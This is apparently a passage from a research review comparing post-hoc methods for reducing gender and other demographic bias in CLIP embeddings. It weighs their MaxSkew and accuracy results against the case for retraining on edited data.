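Post-hoc methods take little compute compared with retraining CLIP. If one of them reduces bias as much as an edited dataset does, most developers have no reason to retrain. Three recent methods show roughly how well a data edit has to perform.

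Zhang and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and train a small extra network to estimate the part of each embedding that encodes an attribute such as gender. They subtract this estimate from the image and text embeddings. During training, one objective makes the estimates for images and texts agree, and another brings the embeddings of descriptions such as "male dancer" and "female dancer" closer together. The network learns from labelled faces, so the method still needs demographic data.

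Lian and colleagues need neither training nor labelled images. For "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes versions that mention each group, and the differences between their embeddings give the directions to suppress. Removing these directions completely would also remove some of the meaning. The method compromises by choosing a new embedding *u* for which

$$
\frac{\text{length of group component in }u}{\text{length of group component in }e}
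=\frac{1-\cos(u,e)}{1-\cos(u_0,e)},
$$

where *e* is the original embedding and *u*₀ is the embedding after complete removal. The left side is the fraction of the group component that remains, and the right side is the loss of similarity to the original as a fraction of the largest loss. If the group component starts with a length of 0.30, the method shortens it to about 0.12. The new embedding has a cosine of 0.98 with the original, compared with 0.95 after complete removal.

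*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the encoder separately for each query and then resets it. If a simple test indicates that the query is sensitive to demographic bias, the adjustment favours groups that are scarce among the top results. In one experiment, applying the same correction to every query cut ImageNet accuracy to 54%, while the selective version kept it at 70%.

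The table gives MaxSkew for each method. Scores from different test sets are not comparable.

| Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | FairFace, gender | 0.218 | 0.080 |
| Zhang and colleagues | FACET, gender | 0.478 | 0.446 |
| Lian and colleagues | Flickr30K, gender | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| Lian and colleagues | COCO, gender and skin tone | 0.134 | 0.101 |
| Han and colleagues | FACET, gender | 0.478 | 0.053 |
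| Han and colleagues | FACET, age | 0.744 | 0.742 |

The loss in quality was small. Zhang and colleagues' method lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 68.1%. Lian and colleagues' method lowered the share of searches with the right image in the top five from 91.0% to 90.4% on Flickr30K and from 83.8% to 81.1% on COCO. Han and colleagues' method raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 70.4%, though mostly because a larger CLIP model guided the adjustments.

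The FACET scores depend heavily on which gender distribution the results are compared with. Han and colleagues describe a companion measure as the distance from a uniform distribution, so these scores probably compare the results with an equal split of men and women. About three-quarters of the people in FACET with a male or female label are men, so a search that ignored gender would score about 0.41. CLIP's 0.478 corresponds to roughly 81% men, and Zhang and colleagues' 0.446 to 78%. Their method may therefore have removed about half of the skew that CLIP adds to the dataset's own imbalance, a larger reduction than the raw scores suggest.

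The age results support this reading. About 69% of the people in FACET with an age label are in the middle group, so a search that ignored age would score about 0.73 when measured against equal shares. CLIP's 0.744 therefore mostly reflects FACET's age distribution. By contrast, Han and colleagues' gender score of 0.053 means their method returned nearly equal numbers of men and women from a mostly male collection, which is the right result if the target is equal shares but not if the target is the collection's own proportions.

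Zhang and colleagues also propose a combined score, ABLE, the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and a fairness term:

$$
\text{ABLE}=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}}+\dfrac{1}{e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}}}.
$$

Zhang and colleagues proposed a score that combines gender skew with ImageNet accuracy. Their debiasing method raised one model's score from 73.9 to 78.4. But a larger CLIP model scored 79.1 without any debiasing because it was more accurate on ImageNet, even though its gender skew was more than twice as high. A combined score can help to compare methods on the same model, but researchers should report skew and accuracy separately. Zhang and colleagues also proposed testing on datasets that the method didn't train on, which is more useful for judging data edits.

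### What editing the data could add

The post-hoc methods leave much of the bias in place. On FACET, Lian and colleagues' method lowered the average gap in recognition between men and women from 8.9 to 8.3 points, and the largest gap from 49.8 to 47.5. These methods can only adjust what the encoders have already learned. If a model was trained on too few pictures of female gardeners to recognise them, subtracting a gender direction won't fix that, but adding more such pictures to the training data might.

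Better data could also weaken a stereotype without removing information about people. In principle, balanced data can teach a model that men and women are equally likely to be doctors while the model still learns to tell them apart. Removing directions from an embedding can lose that information. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten sets of directions that predicted age, a probe's accuracy fell from 71% to 31% on race and from 95% to 55% on gender. A smaller removal did much less damage but left more of the age information in place.

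Training on an edited dataset also changes the model itself, so anyone who downloads the model gets the benefit without installing a correction or running it on each search. Han and colleagues' method takes 111 milliseconds for an ordinary query and 467 for a sensitive one, compared with 4.5 for plain CLIP. They have tested it on only one attribute at a time. Lian and colleagues' formula needs much less computation, but someone still has to name the groups and apply it.

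To test whether these advantages are real, researchers could apply the same post-hoc method to the models trained on the original and edited data. They could then compare four versions: one with no correction, one with only the data edit, one with only the post-hoc method, and one with both. If the version with both does no better than the post-hoc method alone, retraining was not worth doing for that use. If it does better, especially on rare groups or occupations that neither correction targeted, the data edit has changed something that post-hoc debiasing did not.
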